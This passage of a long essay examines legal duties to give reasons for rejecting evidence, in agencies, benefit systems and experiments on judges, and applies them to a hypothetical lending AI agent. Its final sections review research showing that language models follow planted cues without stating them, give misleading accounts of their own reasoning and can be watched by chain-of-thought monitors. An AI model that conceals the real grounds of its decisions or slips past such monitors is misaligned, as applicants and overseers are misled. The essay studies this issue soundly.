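
They also argue that experts know things they can't easily put into words for a judge, so an agency's written reasons may be a poor guide to the quality of its decision. And they think State Farm is unrepresentative. They counted 64 cases from the Supreme Court's 1982 term onwards in which it ruled on whether an agency had acted arbitrarily, and the agency lost only five.

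The argument is persuasive about uncertainty, but under State Farm an agency may already withdraw a rule because the benefits are too uncertain, as long as it explains the evidence it has and doesn't "merely recite" that there is uncertainty. The EPA gave a second-order reason for not measuring groundwater flow, and the agency won. Lack of time is a much weaker excuse for ignoring a document already in the file. The Interior Department had almost two years to read the historian's report. An AI agent would have even less excuse, since it can reread a letter in seconds.

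The argument from tacit expertise is harder to answer, because a model, like an experienced official, may judge well without being able to say how. But someone outside the agency can't distinguish knowledge that is hard to express from a failure to think about the evidence. If courts accepted tacit expertise as a general answer, the agency in Morall could have said that its investigators could tell when someone was lying.

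The win rate also shows little about how agencies fare in the appeals courts, where most challenges end. The 64 cases amount to about two a year, and the Supreme Court often took them to correct lower courts that had been too strict. The rate also doesn't count weak decisions that agencies improved or dropped because they expected a challenge.

### The duty in 2026

The Supreme Court has continued to enforce the duty. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), it suspended a plan to limit air pollution that drifts across state lines. The EPA had calculated the limits for 23 states, and court orders then removed about half of those states from the plan. Five justices thought the agency had probably failed to answer commenters' concern about whether the limits would still make sense with fewer states. Justice Barrett, writing for the other four, doubted that any comment had clearly raised that concern. In *FDA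 v. Wages and White Lion* (2025), all nine justices applied the related duty to explain a change of position, but they rejected the claim that the Food and Drug Administration had unfairly changed its standards for flavoured vaping products.

Pierce cites both decisions as signs that the duty is intact, but thinks the Court could still weaken it. Most of the current justices give great weight to a statute's text, and the APA's text requires much less than State Farm does. It requires only a concise statement of a new rule's basis and purpose, and it does not define "arbitrary". When Congress passed the APA, the Court's most recent decision on that word was from 1935. That decision upheld an agency's order without requiring findings, evidence or an explanation, because the agency's lawyer could suggest a plausible justification. In 2008, Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge and now a Supreme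 Court justice, wrote that a related doctrine, which makes agencies disclose the studies behind a proposed rule, was inconsistent with the APA's text.

The duty may also not apply to decisions that a president makes personally. The Court has held that the president is not an agency under the APA, and Pierce cites a count of 137 statutes that let the president act directly. Pierce wants courts to keep the strong version of the duty and extend it to presidents, so that policy can't swing between extremes after each election without reasons and evidence.

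The duty to answer contrary evidence looks safer in decisions about individual applicants than in general rules. Sections 555(e) and 557(c) expressly require agencies to state their grounds or reasons, and section 706 requires courts to review the whole record. Even a court that followed only the text would have to ask why an agency refused the bakery's grant, though it might accept a much shorter answer about the accountant's letter.

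## Rules that demand reasons for rejecting a particular piece of evidence

Federal agencies generally have to answer only evidence important enough to affect the result, and they make the first judgement about which evidence qualifies. Some American benefit systems have left decision-makers less choice by requiring them to explain why they reject certain evidence, most often a letter from the claimant's own doctor. Such a letter resembles the accountant's letter for the bakery because it comes from a professional who knows the claimant's circumstances and may want to help.

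Three systems have had rules of this kind. Social Security pays benefits to people who are too ill or injured to work. The Department of Veterans Affairs compensates veterans for conditions connected with their service. Many private employers run disability plans for their staff under a federal law on employee benefits.

| System | What triggers the duty | What the decision must contain | Who reviews it | Usual result of an inadequate explanation |
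|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security, claims filed before 27 March 2017 | An opinion from a doctor who treats the claimant | "Good reasons" for the weight it received | Federal district court | A new decision |
| Social Security, later claims | An opinion from any medical source | How persuasive it was, how well supported, and how consistent with other evidence | Federal district court | A new decision |
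| Veterans' claims | Material evidence in the veteran's favour | Reasons for rejecting it | Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims | A new decision |
| Employee disability plans, claims filed after 1 April 2018 | Disagreement with the claimant's doctor, the plan's own expert or a Social Security disability finding | The basis for disagreeing | Federal court | The claimant can sue at once, and the court need not defer to the plan |

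### "Good reasons" for doubting a doctor

Someone whom Social Security has refused twice can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who works for the agency, and can then appeal to the agency's Appeals Council and after that to a federal district court. In 1991 the agency adopted a national rule on opinions from doctors who had treated the claimant. The Social Security Administration (2017) later explained that it had thought these opinions tended to have special value. Judges had to give such an opinion "controlling weight" if medical tests supported it well and it was not inconsistent with other substantial evidence. Otherwise they could give it less weight, but they always had to state good reasons for the weight they chose.

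In *Wilson v. Commissioner of Social Security* (2004), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, treated the requirement to give reasons as a right that claimants could enforce. The agency argued that the file contained enough evidence to justify discounting the opinion of Wilson's doctor, so a second decision would probably be the same. The court sent the case back anyway, reasoning that people whose doctors have told them they are disabled will be bewildered by a refusal that doesn't explain why the doctor was wrong. It left a narrow exception for doctors' opinions so plainly deficient that nobody could accept them.

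*Wilson* therefore goes further than a duty limited to material evidence. A lender under a rule like *Wilson*'s would have to explain how it assessed the accountant's letter even if the missed rent payments were already enough to reject the bakery's application.

When the agency's judge left out an explanation, most courts gave the judge another chance to write one. Gelbach and Marcus (2018), in *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication*, describe a harsher remedy in the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states. Courts there "credited as true" any treating doctor's opinion that the judge had discounted without adequate explanation. If that opinion showed that the claimant was disabled, the court ordered the agency to pay.

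This rule adds a penalty to the test for material evidence. A lender that couldn't explain its doubts about the accountant would have to accept the letter as true and, if the letter was material, make the loan. The penalty gives decision-makers a good reason to write proper explanations, but it also means someone can receive money they aren't entitled to because an official explained a rejection poorly.

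### Why the agency changed the rule

The Social Security Administration's *Revisions to Rules Regarding the Evaluation of Medical Evidence* (2017) ended the special status of treating doctors. The agency's main argument was that many patients now see several professionals in a managed-care organisation and never develop a long relationship with one doctor. Some of those professionals, such as nurse practitioners, had not counted as treating sources. ACUS, a federal agency that studies administrative procedure, had recommended the change. It blamed the old rule for unnecessary litigation, largely because it was often hard to tell who qualified as a treating physician.

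The agency also complained that the courts had "focused more on whether we sufficiently articulated the weight" given to treating doctors than on whether substantial evidence supported the decision. In its view, the courts were reweighing the evidence when they should have deferred. It added that its own judges could not feasibly discuss every factor for every opinion in every claim.

*Wilson* shows that the complaint had some basis, since the court refused to consider whether the evidence would have justified the result. But judging the explanation also lets a court avoid making the decision itself. The agency's lawyers often agreed that the explanations were indefensible. According to Gelbach and Marcus, the lawyers asked courts to send the case back to the agency in about 15% of appeals. The agency's chief judge told colleagues in 2007 that most of the decisions the agency lost in court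 had failed to follow its own policy.

Under the new rule, the agency gives no medical opinion a fixed weight. Its judges must say how persuasive they found each medical source and must address two factors, supportability and consistency. Supportability is how well the source backs the opinion with objective medical evidence and explanations, and consistency is how well the opinion fits the rest of the evidence (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022). Judges have to discuss other factors, such as how long the doctor has known the patient, only when they find differing opinions equally well supported and consistent.

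In one respect, this rule requires a more useful answer than "good reasons" did. If a judge finds an opinion poorly supported, which is close to discounting it, the claimant can reply with test results or a fuller letter. If the judge finds that it conflicts with other evidence, which is closer to outweighing it, the claimant knows which evidence to challenge. The two can still overlap, because a judge may distrust a doctor merely for disagreeing with everyone else in the file.

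The new rule also covers opinions from more people. The agency first proposed requiring judges to discuss opinions from sources such as social workers only if they found those opinions the most persuasive. After objections, including from members of Congress, it extended the duty to every medical source, but not to a spouse, teacher or former employer, who may know best how the claimant copes from day to day. One commenter asked the agency to say it would "evaluate" evidence where the rule said "consider", but the agency refused because "evaluate" might imply that it had to write something down.

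The same revision ended any duty to discuss another agency's decision that the claimant was disabled. The Fourth Circuit had held that Social Security judges must give substantial weight to such decisions by the Department of Veterans Affairs. Gelbach and Marcus note that Social Security never told its judges to follow that ruling, and then removed the department's decisions from consideration. An agency that writes its own duty to give reasons can also exempt evidence it finds awkward to address.

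The courts accepted the new standard. The Ninth Circuit (2022) held that it displaced the court's own requirement of "specific and legitimate" reasons for rejecting an examining doctor's opinion, though the doctor's relationship with the claimant remained relevant. But claimants still sue over explanations. In a recent Eighth Circuit case, the claimant had argued in the lower court only that the judge wrongly analysed the opinions of the people who treated him. The lower court found that substantial evidence supported the judge's finding that those opinions were unpersuasive. The claimant appealed, arguing that the judge had not complied with the 2017 rule.

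### How often courts sent claims back

Federal courts remanded 43% of Social Security appeals from 2011 to 2015. Gelbach and Marcus report that, until the rule changed, the most common flaw was failing to explain adequately why the treating doctor's opinion did not establish disability.

The 43% isn't the share of all refusals that were badly explained, because only claimants can appeal, most give up before they do, and their lawyers get paid only if they win. Claimants who reached court had often spent more than 1,000 days on the claim. As a rough comparison, the agency's internal reviewers found cause for concern in about one in five of a random sample of its awards.

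The rate also depended heavily on where the claimant lived. Courts in Brooklyn sent back about 70% of appeals, and those in Little Rock about 20%. The study behind Gelbach and Marcus's article, quoted by the blog Social Security News (2016), found that judges in the same district tended to remand at similar rates, so a few eccentric judges don't explain the gap. The study attributed part of the variation to the regional appeals courts and suggested that some local hearing offices also produced worse decisions than others. A high remand rate can therefore reflect a strict court, poor decisions by the local office, or both.

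Workload is a likely cause of the bad explanations. The agency asked each judge to decide 500–700 cases a year, often with hundreds of pages of medical records. A judge spent about two and a half hours on a case. If the claimant lost, a decision writer (a kind of law clerk) spent another eight hours drafting the decision. Much of the explanation therefore came from someone who had not made the decision. When a court found fault with the explanation, the judge received the court's ruling but the decision writer did not.

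Later figures suggest that the 2017 rule has not ended the problem. Claimants' lawyers can recover fees from the government in almost all Social Security cases that they win or get sent back to the agency. Social Security News' *EAJA Awards For 2025* (2026) reproduces an official table showing 8,447 of these fee awards in 2025. Courts had remanded 8,646 cases in fiscal year 2015. Fee awards and remands aren't the same measure, and the number of appeals may have changed, so these figures can't show whether the remand rate changed. But by 2025 most appeals must have concerned claims filed under the new rule, and the agency was still losing thousands of them.

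### Veterans' claims

In 1988, Congress imposed a broader duty on the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears appeals inside the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under 38 U.S.C. 7104(d), the Board must state the "reasons or bases" for its findings on every material issue. The statute doesn't mention rejected evidence, but the veterans' court has interpreted the duty to cover it. Under *Caluza v. Brown* (1995), a standard statement of the rule, the Board must assess how credible and informative the evidence is, say what it found persuasive or unpersuasive, and give its reasons for rejecting any material evidence that favours the veteran.

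The rule matters more because the Board must decide for the veteran when the evidence for and against a claim is roughly balanced. The Board can therefore reject a close claim by giving slightly less weight to one favourable letter, and without stated reasons nobody could tell whether it had done so fairly.

The Board has struggled to comply. In 2013 its 61 judges decided 41,910 cases, or 687 each. According to a 2005 GAO report cited by Gelbach and Marcus, the veterans' court reversed or remanded 88% of the Board decisions it reviewed. Yet the Board was reporting accuracy rates above 90%. Its quality reviewers checked one decision in 20, and counted a decision as wrong only if no reasonable judge could have made it.

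Ames, Handan-Nader, Ho and Marcus tested this quality review in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (2020) by comparing decisions the Board had randomly chosen for review with the rest. If review caught bad explanations before the decisions went out, courts should have overturned fewer of the reviewed ones. They found no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. They concluded that the failure probably came from the program's design, because every error reviewers caught would have lowered the accuracy figure the Board wanted to report. A lender auditing its own agent's explanations would have the same incentive to overlook errors.

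In 2025, lawyers for veterans collected 6,834 fee awards from the Department of Veterans Affairs, almost as many as lawyers for Social Security claimants collected from the Social Security Administration.

### Employee disability plans

In *Black & Decker Disability Plan v. Nord* (2003), the Supreme Court declined to apply Social Security's treating-doctor rule to private plans. Nord's own doctor thought his back condition left him unable to work, while a neurologist the plan consulted thought he could do a desk job. The Ninth Circuit had required the plan to justify siding with the neurologist. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that a plan could not arbitrarily ignore a claimant's reliable evidence, but that courts could not require a special explanation whenever a plan preferred other reliable evidence to the treating doctor's view.

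The Court doubted that the treating doctor was always the better witness, since the doctor might have known the claimant only briefly and the plan's consultant might be a specialist. A consultant paid by the plan may have an incentive to find that the claimant can work, but in a close case the claimant's doctor may favor a finding of disability. This is a good argument against automatically trusting one side, but a weaker one against requiring explanations, because doubts about both experts make it more useful to know why the plan chose one of them. The Court left open whether Congress or the responsible agency should require more.

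In December 2016, the Labor Department issued a rule for disability claims filed after 1 April 2018. A plan that refuses benefits must explain any disagreement with the professionals who treated the claimant, with any Social Security disability finding the claimant submitted, and with experts the plan itself consulted, whether or not it relied on their advice. A month after the rule was issued, Social Security stopped requiring its own judges to discuss other agencies' findings.

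That last requirement makes it harder to consult several experts and mention only the convenient one. In the bakery case, it would cover both the accountant's letter and a favourable report that the lender ordered and then dropped from the file. Of the three systems, this one comes closest to requiring reasons whenever sources conflict.

The penalty is also well designed. If a plan breaks the procedural rules in more than a minor way, the claimant can go straight to court, where judges decide the claim without the deference they usually give plans. This penalizes the plan without requiring anyone to assume that the claimant's doctor was right.

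### Stock paragraphs and unstated reasons

Social Security gave its judges a digital template that inserted standard text into their decisions. Before 2012, this text included a paragraph stating that claimants' accounts of their own symptoms were "not credible to the extent they are inconsistent with" the judge's assessment of what work the claimants could do.

In *Bjornson v. Astrue* (2012), Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit pointed out that the template reverses the reasoning. How much someone can work often depends on whether their account of the pain is true, so a judge has to decide whether to believe the account before assessing the ability to work. The template used the conclusion to test the evidence. Its wording looks like a reason for discounting evidence, but it would fit every refusal. A lender could reject any letter by finding it "not credible to the extent that it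 is inconsistent with our view that profits are too low".

Other courts had been complaining about stock language for years. In 2004 the Tenth Circuit said it could not tell from boilerplate on credibility what specific evidence the judge had considered. A district judge in New York wrote in 2014 that "just once" the court would like to see specific reasons for disbelieving a claimant. Still, courts generally let a decision stand if real reasons appeared elsewhere in it, so the boilerplate was often harmless.

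Gelbach and Marcus use the template to argue that courts can find faults that an agency can't find by itself. The Appeals Council would not have objected to the template, because it had to follow the agency's policies too. Gelbach and Marcus propose counting remands by reason and by judge, though they knew of no court that did so. If one judge has many remands for every reason, the problem is probably that judge, but if every judge has many remands for the same reason, the agency has probably given them all a bad instruction. Such counts would suit AI agents well, since a lender may run thousands of applications through the same prompt.

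Some of the agency's judges had reasons they felt unable to write down. One told Gelbach and Marcus, "We know which doctors are trustworthy and which ones aren't", but said this could not go into a decision. The judges see letters from the same doctors that use the same phrases about strikingly similar patients, and may be right to discount them. But in 1995 the Ninth Circuit had criticised a judge for unsupported speculation that doctors were misrepresenting a claimant's condition.

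A judge in this position will presumably give another reason, such as a conflict with a scan. The claimant then spends the appeal arguing about the scan. The courts were right to reject bare suspicion, because it could justify any refusal, but they may also have led judges to hide some of their true reasons. A judge who could cite the doctor's other letters would have a better reason than suspicion. An AI agent with access to past files could find and count those letters, and the claimant could dispute the count.

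### Different outcomes or longer decisions?

GAO's 2007 report *Disability Programs* found that most claimants who won a remand eventually received benefits, and Gelbach and Marcus put the share at 66%. At that rate, the 8,646 remands in fiscal year 2015 would have led to about 5,700 people receiving about $1,500 a month each.

Better explanations don't account for all of these awards. Agency officials told GAO that some claimants' health may have worsened during the long appeal (Social Security News, 2007). A remand can also bring a new hearing with new evidence. And some judges may have granted benefits to be rid of a returned case. Gelbach and Marcus assume that this motive explains a quarter of the awards, though they had no direct measure of it. Even so, most of these people would not have received benefits if the courts had accepted the first decision.

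The effect on everyone else is harder to find. There was roughly one successful remand for every 80 decisions that claimants could have appealed. The average judge decided about 540 cases a year and got about six back, which gave judges little incentive to take more care, especially when the agency was pressing them to work faster. Judges in one hearing office with few remands circulated summaries of court rulings twice a year, while judges in an office with many complained that the courts didn't understand their work. Learning from rulings may reduce remands, or judges with few remands may find it easier to learn from rulings.

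Gelbach and Marcus estimated that court review of disability claims cost society about as much as it gained from correcting individual errors. The legal fees that the agency paid to successful claimants in 2015 would have covered the salaries of about 240 more judges, an increase of 18%. If the lighter workload had prevented seven errors per judge each year, hiring them would have done more good than the courts did by correcting individual errors. Gelbach and Marcus favour court review mainly because it can expose bad policies such as the template, which extra staff would keep following.

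None of this compares similar claims decided with and without the duty. A better test would compare the success rates and decision lengths of claims filed just before and just after 27 March 2017.

The duty also did almost nothing to prevent wrongful awards. Writing a denial took hours and could bring a remand, while an award faced little scrutiny. In fiscal year 2010 David Daugherty, a Social Security judge in West Virginia, granted benefits in 1,280 of 1,284 cases, and he later admitted taking kickbacks from a claimants' lawyer. The courts could not ask why he accepted so much evidence, because the agency generally cannot appeal its own judges' awards. A newspaper exposed him after a colleague contacted it.

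## Whether having to give reasons changes decisions

It is hard to tell from real claims what Social Security judges would have decided if they hadn't had to give reasons. Experimenters can give the same case to two groups and ask only one for reasons. Such experiments suggest that giving reasons can change what people decide, but that the effect depends heavily on when they write the reasons and who will read them.

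Psychologists study this question as part of accountability, the expectation of having to justify oneself to others. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or increases bias. They concluded that it helps mainly when people don't know what their audience thinks and expect to be judged on how they decided. People in that position have good reason to consider both sides and anticipate objections. In other conditions, accountability can lead people to look for arguments to defend a view they already hold. People who know what their audience wants can also adopt its view. For example, a loan officer whose manager wants fewer risky loans could learn to find fault with every accountant's letter.

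### Judges who wrote their reasons first

In *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, Liu (2018) tested how having to give reasons affected the decisions of serving judges in China. An earlier version of the experiments, in Liu's dissertation, involved 145 judges from Zhejiang province. They read about a woman who used her car to chase three robbers, hit their motorcycle and fatally injured one of them. The judges had to decide whether this was lawful self-defence or manslaughter, and choose a sentence. Half also read that she was a government official and that the stolen money was a bribe, which a separate trial would deal with. The bribe had no legal bearing on the case, so any effect it had was bias.

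Some judges decided at once, some wrote brief reasons first, and some had to wait a minute before deciding. The table shows the average sentence each group gave.

| Procedure | No mention of a bribe | Bribe mentioned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided at once | 0.74 years | 2.04 years | 1.30 years |
| Wrote reasons first | 0.62 years | 0.96 years | 0.34 years |
| Waited a minute first | 0.65 years | 0.98 years | 0.33 years |

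Writing reasons before deciding reduced the effect of the bribe on sentences by about three-quarters, but each group had only about 24 judges and the reduction was only marginally significant. The evidence from verdicts is weaker. Among judges who decided at once, the conviction rate was 56% without the bribe and 71% with it. Among those who wrote reasons first, it was 60% without the bribe and 57% with it. None of these differences was statistically significant.

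Waiting a minute reduced the gap in sentences as much as writing did, so the benefit may have come from thinking for longer. Judges who wrote first were also less confident in their decisions, averaging 64% compared with 72% for those who decided at once. Liu takes this as a sign that they had begun to question their first reaction.

The judges also decided a theft case in which the extra fact was a recent conviction for theft. Chinese law treats this as a reason for a longer sentence, and the conviction added roughly a year under all three procedures. This suggests that writing reasons didn't simply make the judges more cautious about everything, which should have shrunk this difference too.

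The published article adds an experiment in which judges delegated the writing of their reasons, as many judges do when they have law clerks draft their opinions. Liu found that delegation reinforced the bias. This is worrying for Social Security, where a decision writer drafts much of the explanation after the judge has decided. It is also a reason not to have one AI model refuse the bakery's loan and another explain the refusal. Liu and Li (2024) examined an arrangement in which a judge decides a case and then revises reasons drafted by an AI. They argued that this could strengthen judges' existing beliefs and amplify their errors, but their experiment with judges gave mixed results.

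Judges may show less of this bias when they have more time. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 American federal judges realistic papers on a car accident and 50 minutes to decide. They found no evidence that sympathy for a party affected the outcome. The judges who decided at once in Liu's manslaughter case had spent about three and a half minutes on it. The two experiments also differed in many other ways, including the country and the type of case, so their results don't contradict each other. But someone who already reads a file slowly may gain little from having to write reasons.

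### Reasons written afterwards

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) had judges decide an appeal and give reasons only after reaching a verdict. The experiment varied the defendant's character, which was legally irrelevant, and whether a weak precedent supported the conviction. The rate at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45 percent between the two defendants, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Yet the judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy and never mentioned the defendant's character.

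Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, found that Chinese judges could use a range of legal techniques to justify decisions influenced by improper factors. Some judges also leave out respectable reasons, such as precedent. Chinese judges are not allowed to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, but Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019), in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, found that the 48 judges in their experiment used precedent without citing it in their written reasons. A rule about which reasons are acceptable can therefore change what people write without changing their decisions much.

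### When giving reasons makes decisions worse

Giving reasons can also make a judgement less accurate. In a 1991 experiment, the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to rate strawberry jams. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with expert tasters than students who just rated the jams. A common explanation is that people give too much weight to whatever is easy to put into words. Liu cites this and similar studies of aesthetic tasks, but considers them irrelevant to judges, whose work is mostly analytical.

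That is true of most legal questions, but less so of deciding whom to believe. The Social Security judge who said he and his colleagues knew which doctors to trust was relying on an impression he couldn't write down. If he had been required to give reasons before deciding, he might have dropped a sound suspicion along with the unsound ones.

People who must explain themselves may also prefer whatever is easiest to defend. *Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment in which advertising agency staff took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, but it could also lead them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to. In lending, a refusal is often easier to defend than an approval, because a bad loan shows up in the accounts and a good borrower turned away does not. A loan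 officer can safely write "profits too low", but one who believed the accountant's letter would have to defend that judgement if the bakery later defaulted.

### What agencies did after losing in court

The duty to give reasons seems to affect more than the wording of decisions, because agencies often change the result after a remand instead of only giving better reasons for it. A large study of federal appeals court decisions, published in 1990 by the law professors Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott, found that agencies made major changes in the challengers' favour after about 40% of remands.

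*Remand and Dialogue* (Walker and Saywell, 2021) followed 213 immigration cases that federal courts had sent back to the immigration authorities. The immigrants won at least some of the relief they had sought in 108 cases (51%) and lost in 44 (21%). The authorities closed or terminated 34 others, which usually left the person free to stay for the time being, and most of the rest were still pending. The success rate is higher in Social Security cases, where about two-thirds of claimants who win a remand eventually receive benefits.

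In one of the immigration cases, the Board of Immigration Appeals had got the date of a previous conviction wrong. It admitted that this mistake was largely why the court had sent the case back, and corrected the date. In another, it considered the court's criticism and "respectfully" reaffirmed its decision. The Board discussed the court's reasons in 79% of the cases, which suggests that it usually understood what was wrong.

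Better reasoning can't explain all the wins. More than 90% of these immigrants had lawyers, and a court had already found fault with the decisions against them, so their cases were probably stronger than most. The median case also took 1.6 years after the remand, and one took 9.2 years, during which people can qualify for relief on new grounds, such as a change in their immigration status. Still, the figures are evidence against the common fear that agencies routinely find another excuse for the same refusal.

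Agencies have more freedom when a court sends back a general rule. In *Agency Behavior and Discretion on Remand*, Glicksman and Hammond (2017) suspect that, unless the court gives specific orders, an agency has almost as much discretion as when it first decided. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency should have considered costs before deciding to regulate hazardous emissions from power plants. An appeals court left the rule in force while the agency addressed the error. Early the next year, the agency reissued the rule, relying on cost data it already had. By then the explanation could change little, because most of the power companies that had challenged the rule had invested in the equipment it required and had asked the court to leave it in place. In another case that Glicksman and Hammond cite, the court set no deadline, and the agency took fifteen years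 to reissue the regulations.

All these studies start from decisions that a court rejected, so they don't measure any improvement an agency made beforehand because it expected to have to give reasons. That may be the duty's largest effect. Walker and Saywell summarise an earlier study by Walker and Matthew Wiener, in which agency officials said in interviews that they used remands in training and internal guidance. This is plausible, but senior officials would probably describe their agencies as willing to learn whether or not it was true.

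### Did the duty slow agencies down?

The duty to give reasons might also deter agencies from making decisions at all. In 1992 the law professor Thomas McGarity argued that strict court review, together with analyses required by Congress and the White House, had "ossified" rulemaking. Agencies had to answer so many objections that they took years over each rule, avoided revising old ones, and turned to informal guidance, which needs much less explanation. The best-known example is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the agency in the seat-belt case. *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), by Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, describes how it retreated from setting safety standards after losses in court and relied more on recalling defective cars. Recalls were easier to defend in court but probably did less for safety.

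Later studies found less of a problem. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2012) counted the rules that the Interior Department issued from 1950 to 1990, measured how long they took, and judged the evidence of serious or widespread ossification to be mixed and relatively weak. William Jordan (2000) looked at rules that the D.C. Circuit had sent back to agencies over about a decade and found that the agencies usually achieved their policy goals eventually. Connor Raso (2010) found little sign that agencies commonly used guidance to avoid making rules.

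These studies are good evidence against the broad claim that agencies can no longer make rules, but weaker evidence about the most ambitious rules, because a count of published rules leaves out any that an agency never attempted. A department that issues hundreds of minor rules on time may still avoid a few difficult ones. The studies also can't isolate the burden of giving reasons, because the other analyses agencies must do grew over the same decades. Both sides may be right if the burden falls mostly on agencies like the car safety regulator, whose rules are technical and whose opponents can afford to sue.

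### What may not carry over to a machine

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) reports the closest experiment to a test of this on AI models. It collected about 50,000 decisions to compare GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, on cases where a legal rule conflicted with the fair result for the person involved. Unlike with humans, requiring reasons made little difference to what the models decided. Asking the models to consider sympathy for the litigant, or to predict what a judge would do, had somewhat more effect.

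This may be partly because the models showed little of the bias that giving reasons seems to reduce in people. They largely ignored fairness when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to do justice. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o the appeal from Spamann and Klöhn's experiment, and it followed precedent and was unmoved by sympathy, the opposite of the human judges. All of these models are also now old. A more useful test for agents would start with a weakness they do have, such as the one Xiao and Yu found when users suggested a wrong answer, and measure whether writing reasons first reduces it.

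As Wasserman Rozen and colleagues pointed out, embarrassment and concern for reputation don't affect a machine. The people who run an agent feel them only after the decision, and only if they read the reasons. More effort can still help a language model if it takes the form of more reasoning. For example, gpt-oss-120b used planted solutions more often at higher reasoning settings. A one-minute pause would do nothing, because a language model works only while it is producing text.

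Whether the reasons come before or after the decision should matter at least as much for a model as it did for the judges. A model produces each word from the text before it, so its reasons can influence a decision only if it writes them first. The audience's views may also matter. A user's wrong suggestion made some models less accurate, so a lender that wants an honest assessment of the accountant's letter should avoid telling its agent which result it hopes for.

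In a remand, someone else finds the fault and orders a new decision, so the process doesn't depend on the decision-maker's feelings. An agent could make that new decision in minutes instead of 1.6 years. But the immigration board had the court's criticism when it decided again, and the lender's agent would need an equally clear explanation of what went wrong the first time.

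## Whether an agent's stated reasons are the ones that moved it

Suppose the lender's agent records that it discounted the accountant's letter because the letter was unsigned. The bakery can get the letter signed in an afternoon, but that won't change the decision if the missing signature had nothing to do with the refusal.

A stated reason is faithful to the degree that it matches what produced the decision. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets a high standard by requiring a faithful explanation to identify every causally important factor and correctly describe how those factors led to the result. The explanation can leave out minor computations, just as a credit notice can leave out minor factors.

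The lender could get the agent's reasons from its chain of thought, the text the model writes while working towards an answer. The lender could also ask the agent afterwards why it refused, though that answer can't have influenced the decision. Or it could use a separate tool to translate the model's internal activity into words.

Explanations written afterwards can be wrong even about simple tasks. Barez and colleagues describe a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation as it added 36 and 59. The model partly relied on something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it had got the answer, it described the standard method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

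### Planted cues

Researchers usually test chain of thought by planting a cue that should be irrelevant, checking whether it changes the model's answer, and then reading the chain of thought to see whether it mentions the cue. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often went on to pick that letter, but their reasoning never mentioned the pattern. When the cue favoured wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36% and the models wrote detailed arguments for those answers.

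Those models did not have today's training in long reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues gave two models that did have it questions with added hints, such as "the answer is C". Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

More recent open-weight models vary widely in how often they acknowledge a hint that changed their answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested twelve of them on 498 questions with six types of hint, and found rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also varied by type of hint, and was only 53.9% for hints that played on the models' tendency to agree with people.

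A model's private reasoning may also acknowledge an influence that is missing from the answer users see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that, by a keyword count, 87.5% of the private reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the visible answers. Keyword counts are a crude measure, since a text can mention a hint without acknowledging that the model followed it. But the gap is large, and a lender that based its notices on the visible answers would miss most of these acknowledgments.

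These rates may overstate the problem. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because it may still accurately describe steps that contributed to the answer. That is a fair defence of the reasoning as a whole, but it wouldn't help an applicant whose case was decided by the omitted influence. The rates also depend on the test. In another experiment that Barez and colleagues cite, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 39% in Chen's.

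Cue tests measure only whether a model mentions an influence that researchers planted. A model that always mentions it could still invent its other reasons for rejecting evidence. If an agent says it rejected a document because the signature was missing, checking that reason requires adding the signature and seeing whether the agent still rejects the document.

### Explanation or monitoring

Barez and colleagues conclude that chain of thought is not an explanation unless someone verifies it by other means. They also think researchers rely on it too readily. They estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought made methods or safety arguments depend on the text being faithful. An AI model did most of the classifying, so the figure is approximate.

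Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, defend a more limited use of a model's written reasoning, in which an automated monitor reads it and flags signs of misbehaviour, such as "Let's hack". The monitor can be useful even if the written reasoning is incomplete, because it only has to catch some of the misbehaviour that other checks would miss.

Most language models pass information through a series of layers, and they can get a result from a late layer back to an earlier one only by writing it down and reading it again. A long enough sequence of reasoning steps must therefore pass through the text the model writes. On shorter tasks, a model may write out its reasoning by habit, but it doesn't have to.

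The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues accept the use of chain of thought for monitoring, and Korbak and colleagues accept that it is an incomplete record. When an agent rejects evidence, the important question is how much reasoning the rejection takes. Working out whether three years of accounts support the accountant's claim may take many steps. Distrusting a letter because the applicant paid for it probably takes very few, so the model could do it without writing out any reasoning and then give a more respectable reason. Korbak and colleagues' argument therefore gives the least assurance about rejections like the second, which are the ones a duty to give reasons is most needed to expose.

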